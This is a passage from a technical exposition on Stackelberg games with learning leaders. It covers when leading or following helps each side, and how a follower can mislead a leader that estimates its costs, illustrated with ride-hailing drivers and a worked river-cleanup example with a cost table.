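If B is at most 1, the order makes no difference. Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, that neither side does worse when the agents lead, provided only people with a negative true label can manipulate their features. In simulations with B = 2, both sides did better with the agents leading when 10 or 50 percent of the labels were positive, but the order made no difference to the long-run results at 90 percent. Each simulation used 10 million updates by the faster player, 200 in each of 50,000 rounds, for a problem with a single feature.

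These results depend on the costs. In the quantity duopoly, the follower earns less than under simultaneous play, so a firm would not want to react faster if that made it the follower. In the river example, the leader does better by reacting than by keeping to a fixed schedule when b = 2, but worse when b = 0, as the stage-by-stage solution showed.

### Followers who mislead a learning leader

A follower that understands how the leader learns can exploit it. In ride-hailing, for example, drivers can act as the leader even though the platform sets the prices. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study of drivers who sometimes log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then log back on.

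In the river example, a follower could do the same to a leader who is estimating its cost. Suppose the follower's true cost of effort is v², and each year the leader infers a from the previous year's response. The follower first acts as if its cost were 2v², so the leader announces a fixed removal of ¼ for the next year. The follower then chooses its true best reply to that rule, which reveals its true cost, and the leader returns to the rule with slope ½.

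| Year | Follower removes | Follower's true cost | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest follower, slope ½ | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.500 |
| Pretending, slope ½ | 0.139 | 0.328 | 0.534 |
| Taking advantage, slope 0 | 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.547 |

The follower lowers its average cost to 0.305 by alternating between pretending and taking advantage, while the leader's average rises to 0.540. The leader would do better to decide stage by stage, which gives it a cost of 0.509 and requires no knowledge of a. If the leader learned for one year and then kept its rule, the follower would add 0.015 to its cost in the first year and save 0.031 in every later year. But if the leader kept learning and the follower never stopped pretending, the follower would gain nothing, because it would have to remove ¼ every year to keep up the pretence.

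Zheng and Basar's geometry shows why the follower prefers the leader to misjudge its cost. The leader's correct rule is the line tangent to the follower's cost ellipse at the desired pair of actions. If the leader misjudges the follower's cost in either direction, its rule is a different line through the same point. That line enters the ellipse, so the follower can choose a point on it where its cost is lower than at the desired pair.

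A follower that considers how its choice will affect the leader's next announcement is the shaping player in opponent shaping. The convergence guarantees for learning leaders do not cover such a follower because it violates their assumptions. Ratliff and Fiez assume that the agents respond to the current incentives with an equilibrium or a fixed learning rule. The externality and trial-change methods assume that the followers' learning would converge to an equilibrium for the current incentives or tolls.
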